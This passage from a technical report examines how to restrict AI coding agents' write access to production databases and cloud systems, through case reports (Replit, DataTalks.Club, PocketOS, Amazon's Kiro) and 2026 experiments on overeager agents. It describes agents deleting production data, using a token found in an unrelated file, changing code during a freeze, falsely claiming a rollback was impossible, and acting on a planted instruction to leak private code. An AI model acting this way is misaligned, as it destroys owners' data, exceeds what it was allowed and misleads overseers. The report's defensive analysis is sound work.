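PostgreSQL checks that `shop_agent` may run the function, then changes the order using the administrator's rights. The function is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. A filter that allowed only commands beginning with SELECT would not block this one.

The remedy is to revoke the public right to execute the function and grant it only to support staff. PostgreSQL recommends doing so in the same transaction that creates the function, so that other roles never have a chance to use it. Revoking the right from `shop_agent` instead has no effect. *checking your privileges* (2024) explains that REVOKE only removes an existing grant. The agent had no grant of its own and was using the one given to everybody.

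A read-only transaction would also have stopped `cancel_order`, because PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists UPDATE among the commands that such a transaction disallows. The session setting is worth having in addition to the grant because it can block writes by a function that the administrator overlooked. If the agent turns the setting off, the grant still protects the tables from direct changes.

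### Cloud deny policies and replicas

A cloud deny policy can cover a whole organisation, whereas a database role protects one database. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a rule that blocks any call to an MCP tool unless the attribute `tool.isReadOnly` is true. An administrator can attach the rule to a project, a folder of projects or the entire organisation, and in the published example it applies to all users. If the attribute is missing, the rule treats it as false and the call fails with an error.

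Google can rely on read-only labels more than a harness can, because it runs both the tools and the system that checks their labels, so it doesn't have to trust a third party's description. The system would still let a write through if a tool were wrongly labeled read-only.

The policy can't control tools on MCP servers that Google doesn't run, so it wouldn't cover a server that the shop wrote for its own orders database. It also can't use these attributes to control some of Google's own services, such as the Resource Manager server. The attributes apply only to the permission for calling MCP tools, so if the agent can use the same credential to call Google's ordinary programming interfaces, the shop has to restrict that access separately.

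A replica can block writes more completely. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* describes a server that keeps copying changes from the main database and answers queries, but accepts no changes from its own users. Its read-only setting can't be turned off while the server is a replica, and requesting a read-write transaction returns an error. `cancel_order` would fail there too, because even the administrator can't update a row on the replica.

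This protection ends if the main database fails and the replica takes over. Open sessions stay connected during the switch and can then start read-write transactions on what is now the live database, so an agent reading from a replica still needs the SELECT-only role. Functions on the replica can also write to other databases, because the replica blocks writes only to its own data.

### Letting approved changes through

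Under a propose-and-apply split, the agent drafts the repair for the stuck orders and something else carries it out. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, justify this split by arguing that a system should treat a model's output as "an input to authorization, not as the authorization decision". A checkpoint outside the model has to compare each action with what the person behind the request is allowed to do and what that person has delegated to the agent.

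At the shop, the agent might find 4,000 orders that look like duplicates and write a script to delete them. A separate program runs the script on a staging copy of the database and counts the rows it deletes. An engineer checks the script and the count. If they look right, the program runs the script on the live database with its own write credential, which the agent never has. The program must run exactly the text that the engineer approved, because otherwise the agent could change the script after the check.

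This is harder when the change happens in somebody else's system. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking succeeds, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel but is left with a nonrefundable flight. A reviewer who approved the bookings one at a time could make the same mistake, so the reviewer needs to see the whole plan and its prices before the agent buys anything.

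MCP's labels cannot show whether a tool offers such a quote, a trial run or a temporary hold. They also provide no way to check whether an earlier call worked. If the shop's repair program sends a refund and gets no reply, the refund may still have gone through, so trying again may pay the customer twice. The company has to learn how each tool handles these cases before letting a program apply changes through it.

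Another approach, which Surapani and colleagues call just-in-time provisioning, is to give the agent write access for one task and then take it away. The agent has a permanent identity that proves which program it is but permits very little. When it needs to act, a separate service checks the request and issues a narrow credential that soon expires. GitHub already supports part of this, since a GitHub App can obtain tokens that last an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. Short-lived credentials reduce the time in which a mistake or theft can do damage, but they don't make the agent safer during that time, and deleting a table can take less than a second.

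Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible version, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Borrowed permissions expire, and holding them uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent sees the price of each option before choosing one. The price per minute is

cost = s × Σ(h × w)

where w is the power of each borrowed permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration), h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests, and s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of properties. In their example, the forbidden combination comes from Meta's Rule of Two. With one of the three properties s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price.

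Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent's baseline access to public issues already counts as exposure to untrusted text, so s is 1.5 and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds a second property, which raises s to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then asks for write access. Because this is a repeated request, the combined rate rises to about 14 units a minute. The agent finishes six minutes later and returns both permissions, having used 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the outset would have used 240.

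In a second example, a public issue contains a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories before the budget blocks the ninth. The fixed rule prevents the leak by blocking the agent from publishing anything, because publishing would complete the forbidden combination.

These numbers come from a short simulation with illustrative parameters. Nobody has yet shown that real models borrow less when they can see the prices. The guarantees require every route to a resource to go through the service that issues the credentials, and a password left in a configuration file would break that condition. An attacker could also stop legitimate work by making the agent waste its budget.

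### Backups under separate credentials

If a bad change comes through the repair program or a borrowed credential, the shop needs a way to undo it. A replica doesn't provide one, because when someone drops a table on the main database, PostgreSQL drops it on the replica too, cancelling any conflicting queries there.

If one credential can delete both the database and its backups, a single command could leave the shop with nothing to restore. The shop should keep its backups under an account that neither the agent nor the repair program can use. The backup program needs permission to read the database and add new copies, but not to delete old ones; a different account can handle deletions.

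### What the restrictions cost

Each restriction sometimes blocks something harmless. Google's locked sessions reject functions written in the database's procedural languages, whatever they do, until an administrator puts them on an approved list. If the shop adds a table of delivery errors, `shop_agent` can't read it until someone grants access, which could be a nuisance during an outage. Replicas cancel long queries that conflict with incoming changes. This is more likely on tables that change often, probably including an orders table. A replica also lags slightly behind the main database, so the newest failed order may be missing.

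Requiring approval delays the agent and may not add much scrutiny. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, in which case the prompts mostly just delayed the agent. But if users had stopped reading the prompts, they would have approved harmful requests too.

Writing the rules also takes work, which doesn't always add much protection. Chen and Lin estimate that completing a faulty blocklist would mean adding 217 commands on average. The shop's administrator needed three commands to create the SELECT-only role, which blocks direct deletions however the agent words them. The role needs upkeep as tables and functions change, but for a database it gives much more protection for the work involved.

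People often skip this work. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Those workflows ran fixed steps, so the permissions they needed should have been easier to predict than an agent's.

Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy governance drives staff to run unregistered agents, often with shared keys or credentials stored on their own machines. They propose quick registration and easy access to narrow credentials, so that the approved route is the easiest one.

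## Case reports of agents that damaged production systems

Three people whose agents deleted live data between July 2025 and April 2026 have published accounts detailed enough to trace what access each agent had and where the data was restored from. Information about a fourth case, an outage at Amazon in December 2025, comes from unnamed employees who spoke to the Financial Times and from Amazon's reply.

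### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded the business-software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app for its members with the agent on Replit, a platform for creating and hosting software. He declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and according to SaaStr the agent received eleven warnings about it in capital letters. The agent changed code during the freeze anyway, and it also deleted the production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025), working from Lemkin's posts, gave nearly the same figures.

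No permission restriction prevented the deletion. The app used one database for both development and live use, so an agent that could write to the test data could also write to the real data. SaaStr had assumed that the app had a separate database for each. The agent ran the destructive commands after its queries returned no results. SaaStr describes this as the agent panicking, but why an empty result led to a deletion remains unexplained.

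The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Replit's rollback feature restored the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described the feature and said it covered database changes.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and production databases, a one-click restore and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

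Replit's current arrangement is stricter. According to its *Development and production databases*, the agent can read production data through a replica but can't change it. If the agent adds or removes a column in the development database, the change reaches production only when the owner publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the owner's approval. The owner can still lose data if the agent has renamed a column, because publishing deletes the old column's contents unless the owner confirms that the change is a rename.

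### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, accepts the blame for the second case. DataTalks.Club runs standalone courses on a platform hosted by Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Grigorev wanted to move another website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS too. The agent, Claude Code, worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description and records what it manages in a state file.

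Claude Code recommended keeping the new site's setup separate from the course platform's. Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion then took four steps, all in about an hour on the night of 26 February:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of any existing infrastructure, and when the agent ran it, it began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run.
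2. Grigorev told the agent to work out which resources were new duplicates and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent announced that it would use `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it run.

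The command deleted the database and its automated snapshots, the private network, the servers and the load balancers. The deleted data included two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the course platform was in danger only once the old state file was restored. With the newer file, the same command would have removed only what Terraform had created that evening.

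Grigorev couldn't see any surviving snapshot, so he paid for a higher tier of AWS support, which added about 10% to the bill. The support staff found a snapshot on their side and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev, not the provider, made the changes that followed. They include backups that Terraform doesn't manage, deletion protection, a state file stored online and a daily test that restores the latest backup and queries it. Grigorev no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands or write files.

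### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, describes the deletion of the company's production data on 24 April in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted about 30 hours later. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of cloud storage, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

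The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it also permitted other deletions. The agent used the token to delete the volume that held both the production database and Railway's ordinary backups, in a single request that took nine seconds.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the principles it had broken and quoted a rule against running destructive commands in `git`, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user requests them. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as evidence of what went wrong, but it is weak evidence because the agent produced it after the event, in answer to a question. Replit's agent produced a false explanation of this kind about the rollback. The logged request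 is much better evidence, and Railway published the same command.

Accounts of the recovery conflict mainly because they were written at different times. In the earlier post, Crane describes restoring a three-month-old backup that lacked every later reservation, and complains that Railway still couldn't tell whether anything more was recoverable. In Railway's later statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered the database and that the customer is "back up with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April confirming the recovery. PocketOS got its data back, but only after a weekend in which rental firms had no record of bookings for customers arriving at the counter.

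Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about what Railway tokens can do. Crane wrote that every token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to a workspace or to a single project and environment, and says that the process for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. A narrower token would have exposed less of the account to damage. But a token for the production project might still have been able to delete that project's storage, since Abdelwahab mentions no tokens restricted to one operation, such as managing domains.

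Railway now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. It also delays the deletion of backups, and has promised to show customers more clearly what a token can do when they create one.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon, December 2025

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to delete an environment and rebuild it. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers involved hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

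Amazon attributes the event to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

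Amazon calls the interruption brief, but its statement doesn't give a duration or address the claim that Kiro deleted the environment. The newspaper's sources described a second outage involving another Amazon tool. Amazon denies that any second event affected AWS, and no public evidence shows which account is correct.

Both accounts describe someone working with more access than the job should have allowed, so the dispute matters less to the question of permissions than it first appears. If anything, Amazon's version is the better argument for least privilege, because an overly broad role is dangerous whether a person or an agent uses it. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack observed that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Neither account mentions lost data, so Amazon apparently had to restore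 a service rather than data.

### Whether read-only access would have helped

| Case | Would a read-only credential for production have prevented the damage? | Could the agent have done its job with one? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes | Yes, with a separate development database to write to |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes | No, because a migration creates and changes infrastructure |
| PocketOS | Not while a stronger token was within reach | Yes, because the task was in staging |
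| Kiro | Yes | Not if, as the press reported, the job was to make changes |

The Replit incident is the clearest case for read-only access. An agent building an app has to make constant changes, but none of them have to touch live records. Under Replit's later design, the agent can do this work with a read-only view of production. Lemkin also wanted no changes at all during the freeze.

The PocketOS agent had no reason to access production, and nobody had deliberately given it a production credential. Issuing it a read-only one would have made no difference, since it would still have found the domain token. Keeping that token somewhere the agent couldn't read would have helped.

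A read-only credential would have saved the DataTalks.Club database by preventing the agent from carrying out the migration. The agent could still have inspected the account and drafted a plan for someone else to carry out. The relevant safeguard is review before a change takes effect, and Grigorev caught a problem in only one of two reviews that evening. In the first, Grigorev saw a list of the resources Terraform was creating and knew at once that something was wrong. In the second, Grigorev saw only the agent's plausible reason for using `terraform destroy`. A list of what the command was about to delete would have included the course database. Reviewers need to see a change's effects, because the reason given for a command can sound sensible even when the command would do serious damage.

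Grigorev now has the agent generate a plan, reads it and runs the commands by hand. This is the most cautious form of a propose-and-apply split, and it uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Grigorev is also considering a separate AWS account for the new site, which would take less work. An agent with full write access to that account and none to the old one could do most of the migration without being able to reach the courses.

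Amazon's peer review for production access is the same kind of safeguard.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), who also staged such mistakes in a laboratory, observe that instructions failed in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, and that a layer beyond the agent's reach saved the data each time. The point about instructions fits DataTalks.Club less well, because Grigorev read the proposal to run `terraform destroy` and allowed it. The point about recovery holds for all three, but it should worry other customers, because none of the people affected had planned the recovery. Lemkin's agent had told him there was nothing to roll back to, Grigorev couldn't see the snapshot that AWS held, and Crane spent more than a day not knowing whether Railway had a copy. Backups under separate credentials would have given them a recovery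 they could plan for.

### Deletions that did no harm

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off the step that asks a person to approve each of their agents' commands, because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued `DROP TABLE` commands, which delete entire tables, against production systems.

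Both were temporary tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild. A review of the agents' settings, session records and database logs found that the commands matched the intended work and that no production data was lost. The organisation didn't class either event as a security incident.

Salomon and colleagues still regard the setup as a vulnerability, because no control would have treated a customer table differently from a scratch table. They recommend read-only production access by default, with temporary write permission on request and extra authorisation before anyone changes a production table's structure.

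A read-only rule would have blocked useful, harmless work here, and the developers had already shown how they respond to obstacles. Limited write access might suit them better. In PostgreSQL, for example, an administrator could let the agent create tables in a scratch area and give it only SELECT elsewhere. The agent would own the tables it created, so it could drop those but not the company's.

The three researchers work for the security company Bluebear Security and have withheld the underlying records as confidential. They present the episode as an illustration and make no claim about how common such setups are. The account is valuable because people seldom have a reason to write about near misses like this one, so few are published.

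### The Agent Incident Registry

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered public reports of agent-related events disclosed from 2022 until 5 September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needed a source they could retrieve and a quotation from it establishing the event. They set aside 52 leads that had no such source.

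One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person checked all of them. Because the second person could see the first one's labels, the check can catch slips but doesn't measure whether two people would have classified the events the same way.

The registry separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. Replit's deletion counts as realised. EchoLeak, the hidden-email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, counts as demonstrated, because nobody documented a victim. The distinction changes the picture considerably:

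| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or attempts seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failures with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerabilities that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 |
| All records | 487 | 184 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve realised harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this figure mostly reflects the mix of sources. For example, if researchers published another hundred demonstrations, the percentage would fall even if no deployed agent had become safer.

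The paper does not report what share of its records involve destructive actions, but its tables give an upper limit for the accidental ones. In 82 of the 92 failures with no attacker, the system itself acted. Many of those involved machines operating in the physical world. Generative systems, the category that includes language-model agents, accounted for 38 of the 82, and 34 of those did real harm. Accidental deletions like the one at Replit must be among those 38 records, or about 8% of the registry, which also cover other mishaps such as an agent publishing something without being asked. Deletions that an attacker provoked would fall under other categories.

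The 8% figure is a share of published reports and does not measure the share of danger. One website, run by an independent researcher, supplied more records on generative systems that acted than any other source. Harm occurred in 24% of all records in that group. The figure rose to 31% when Kumar and colleagues excluded the website's records, and to 40% when they excluded the ten largest sources.

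The registry can't show that requiring human approval for important actions made agents safer, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. In the same group of records, realised harm occurred in 8% of those on agents that needed such approval, against 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. But only two of the 25 records on agents that needed approval came from real use. The other 23 were disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never count as realised harm whatever the agent's autonomy. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, so it has an interest in how they present the problem.

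### The runs that nobody counts

None of these sources records how often agents work on production systems without trouble, and nobody knows how many disasters went unreported, so the four cases don't establish a failure rate. To use invented numbers, if agents with write access made ten thousand production changes in the months the cases span, four disasters would be one in every 2,500 changes, and most companies would be reckless to allow that access. If agents made a hundred million changes, the rate would be one in 25 million.

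Few accounts describe agents in ordinary operation. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026), a developer on Amazon's Kiro team, reports that 96.9% of the tool calls by the team's incident-diagnosis agent only read data. This helps explain why read-only access suits diagnosis, but the figure doesn't measure how often the agent fails, and a company that sells the agent chose to publish it.

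Failures also reach the public selectively. Lemkin and Crane posted about theirs on X while they were still happening, Grigorev writes a newsletter, and Amazon's outage became known because employees talked to a reporter. A failure at a company with no such outlet, or with lawyers who advise silence, may never become public. AWS publishes roughly one full post-mortem a year, by The Stack's count, though it says it reviews incidents internally whatever their effect on customers.

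The cases also lack a comparison with people. Engineers deleted production databases long before agents did, and a tired person could also run Terraform with the wrong state file. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but its statement contains no figures to verify this.

A single case can still refute a universal claim. The Replit case shows that repeated written instructions don't reliably stop an agent, and the PocketOS case shows that a token meant for a minor job can destroy a database. It is harder to show that a restriction works, because successes leave little to report. If a database blocks an agent's deletion, the only trace will probably be an error message in a log. The registry lacks control outcomes for 390 of its 487 records, and Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that hold.

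## Experiments on agents that hold write access

Experimenters, unlike people who collect case reports, can count every run, including those that go well. They can also repeat a task while changing one thing, such as the wording of the request or the agent's permissions. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026 with agents that could edit files, change data or run commands.

### How often agents exceed a harmless task

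In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were junk, two belonged to the project, and one, `.env.old`, was the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the agents destroyed `.env.old`.

They call such an action overeager, and their formal definition amounts to this:

overeager = the request does not authorise the action, and the action either changes something or reads a sensitive location

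A request can authorise an action without mentioning it. The researchers list the sensitive locations, such as folders of login keys, in advance.

Unstated permission is hard to test, because an agent whose prompt spells out what it may touch only has to follow the text. The researchers therefore wrote two versions of each scenario that differed only in whether they included a block stating what the user consents to. In these paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the block was present, but did so at a rate of 17.1% when it was removed. Removing the block raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points on every underlying model they compared. A clear statement of scope evidently helps, although users seldom write one and repeated warnings didn't stop the Replit agent.

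The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, with six models. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the harness.

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because every scenario contains a trap, and Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent set off more traps than a scripted cautious one. They also ran the agents with permission prompts switched off.

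*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, kept the definition but changed how the scenarios are chosen. It paired four agents with five models and gave each of the 20 pairs 500 runs. The scenarios fall into 120 kinds, according to the type of overreach they invite and how the user expresses consent. For each kind, the program estimates the failure rate with a Beta distribution that starts at Beta(1, 1). Each failure adds 1 to the first number, and each clean run adds 1 to the second, so three failures in four runs give Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 67%. The program then draws a random value from each distribution and favours the kinds with the highest draws, within a minimum and maximum for each type of overreach. As a result, it runs more scenarios of the kinds where the agent has already failed. It also adds one or two small pressures to each scenario,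 such as an extra line in the prompt.

Of the 10,000 runs, 19.51% included an overeager action. Rates ranged from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for OpenHands with GLM-5. Because the program searches for failures, ordinary users should see overeager actions less often.

In both studies, the harness mattered more than the model. In the second, the harness explained 56% of the variation between harness-model pairs, the model explained 21%, and particular combinations of the two explained the rest. But the results conflict on which harness is safe. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first study but was part of the worst pair in the second. The second study used a different set of models, sampled adaptively, and counted any file that the agent added or deleted without being asked. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, so neither ranking is a good basis for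 choosing a harness.

Much higher rates come from Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*. They placed 13 models in project folders with source code, configuration files and version history, and set 716 tasks with three kinds of hazard:

- The folder contains planted instructions, for example in a build file.
- Nobody is attacking, but a risky shortcut is available. An agent might fix a permission error by running `chmod -R 777`, which gives every user full access to the files.
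- The request is reasonable in general, but something in the folder shows that it is unsafe here. Resetting a database is routine in development and disastrous in production.

Even the best model caused a harmful violation in more than 54% of runs, and no model completed more than 31.0% of tasks safely. Kaya and colleagues point out that the rate changed little between models with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters. The results differ from those of the overeager-agent studies partly because Hu and colleagues count a violation even when an agent only recommends an unsafe action.

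Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had looked much safer on nine earlier benchmarks, with unsafe rates near zero on most of them. However, on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, they complied with only 32.2% and 53.6% respectively, so some of that apparent safety came from refusing too much.

### Replaying real incidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, took their scenarios from reported incidents. Their system, ROGUE-AI, builds two copies of each incident's environment. One contains the hazard that the report blames, and the other is a control without it. The effect of the hazard on a given model is then

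effect = P(harm, hazard present) − P(harm, hazard removed)

where P is the probability of harm in a session. Program code decides whether the reported harm occurred by inspecting the final files, rows or payments, and ignores what the agent says it did.

In the replay of the Replit deletion, the user reports a broken search feature during a code freeze. The project's tests use the same database as the live site, and running them recreates a table, wiping the production records in it. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, never wiped the records, even in another 60 runs.

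Across 108 replays of 96 incidents, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions. The rate in control sessions was at most 1%, so the hazards rather than the tasks caused nearly all the harm. The higher rates apply only when a known hazard is present, and the replays don't measure how often agents will encounter one at work.

In 51 of the replays, none of the five models caused harm in the main runs. Later attempts reproduced the harm in 39 of those by using older models, allowing more turns or restoring missing details. No attempt reproduced the cloud versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions, probably because the public reports omit most of what happened in the session before the harmful command.

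A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 replays, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set. It couldn't be compared on the remaining replays, mainly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies. Better models seem to reduce this kind of harm, but 12% is still far too high for a production database.

Differences between the replayed incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained 2%. This is consistent with the finding about harnesses, because Wang and colleagues ran nearly everything in one harness of their own. They also replayed ten of the destructive incidents in two commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, without approval prompts. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, always in the same incident. In that incident, the agent was reorganising files stored in iCloud,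 Apple's online storage, and some of the files on the computer were empty placeholders. The agent copied the placeholders, then deleted the originals.

Of the 72 incidents in ROGUE-AI's collection that did real harm, 62 involved no attacker. A filter for planted instructions would not catch accidents like these, because they involve no planted instructions. The Agent Incident Registry is split much more evenly between incidents with and without an attacker, probably because ROGUE-AI's collection excludes agents whose owners were malicious.

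The researchers instead tried adding a warning after every tool output, using replays that a model had usually failed. The warning named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other models caused harm in up to 62% of theirs. With a neutral note of the same length, the harm rate stayed between 83% and 98%. Restating the rule in the user's message left it between 67% and 80%. The warning works best for a hazard that somebody has already identified, and a company that knows its tests drop the production database can run them on a different database.

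One group of the study's defences, which combines scoped credentials, allowlists, denylists and spending caps, is close to read-only access. With these defences in place, harm still occurred in 26 of 730 sessions (3.6%) across the five models. When the researchers altered the scenarios to get round the defences, harm rose to 98 of 352 sessions (28%). The alterations mostly defeated checks on an action's form. For example, an agent barred from certain web addresses fetched the same data from an address that wasn't on the list. A database role would not have that weakness, but the published totals don't separate credentials from the other checks.

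No harm occurred in the 135 sessions in which a simulated user had to confirm actions. This user approved only what the task required, whereas real users approve most prompts. Confirmation seems to have hindered GPT-5.6-luna, which completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation and 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without any defence, although the tasks differed between the two conditions.

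### Whether agents choose modest permissions

An agent with broad rights could still limit itself to the narrowest tool that does the job. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested whether labels showing each tool's privilege would encourage this. They used 544 existing scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones that the task never requires. For instance, an agent can change an employee's manager through the personnel system or by writing directly to its database, which bypasses the usual checks. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works.

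The labels gave each tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. Separately, the researchers tried an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure. Of the eight models, Qwen3.5-397B showed the largest drop from the labels alone:

| Information given to Qwen3.5-397B | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
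|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The privilege labels halved premature use of powerful tools but barely changed how often the agent eventually used one. It tried each of the three ordinary tools once, then used a powerful one anyway. When it was also given the instruction, it more often retried an ordinary tool and succeeded. Irrelevant labels showing response times didn't reduce premature use on any model, so the reduction came from the information about privilege.

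The agents escalated to powerful tools mostly after errors. Two smaller Qwen3 models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when every tool worked, and in 70.4% and 87.7% when the ordinary tools failed first. This is worrying for anyone who plans to use agents during outages, when ordinary tools are more likely to fail.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks without extra information. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. An engineer might be happy with that on a production system, though the benchmark counts it as a failure. Labels take little effort to add, but an agent can ignore them, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend using them in addition to enforced limits.

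Another approach takes the choice away from the agent. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small classifier to predict from a task's description which of 15 permissions the task needs. A fixed ceiling for each department limits what the classifier can grant. Noyan used 600 invented requests at a fictional company and tested the classifier on 100 of them held out from training.

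Noyan scores exposure by weighting each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight have 2 and three have 1, so an agent with all of them scores 31. If the system leaves an agent with one permission of weight 3, it removes 28 of the 31 points, or 90%. On this measure, department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the exposure, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%.

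The score counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that denied everything would get 100%. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission from 21% of tasks, more than double the 10% limit Noyan had set beforehand. No agent carried out the tasks, so the trial measures exposure and not harm. It does support Noyan's argument that permissions chosen for a role are much too broad for most single tasks. The trial also treats reading a database as one of the riskiest permissions, with a weight of 3.

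### Scripted mistakes on four databases

Kaya and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing database permissions. They registered their hypotheses in October 2026, before the main runs. In the first of two parts, a script applied 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or updating every row, to PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. This part used no AI model, so differences in the results come from the databases and their settings.

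The test data belonged to an imaginary shop, and the researchers marked every fiftieth record as protected. After each mistake they tried to restore the data with whatever the setup provided, then counted a permanent loss if any protected record was still missing or altered. They compared these setups:

| Setup | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Default login | The account in the vendor's quick-start guide, usually an administrator |
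| Least-privilege login | The vendor's recommended limits, which allow reading, adding, changing and deleting rows but not dropping tables or altering their structure |
| Command filter | The default login behind a list of forbidden patterns, in a simple and a stronger version |
| Both | The least-privilege login behind the stronger filter |
| No preparation for recovery | Only what the database keeps by default |
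| Minimum backup | A backup made with the vendor's documented tools |

SQLite has no user accounts, so the researchers could not give it a least-privilege login.

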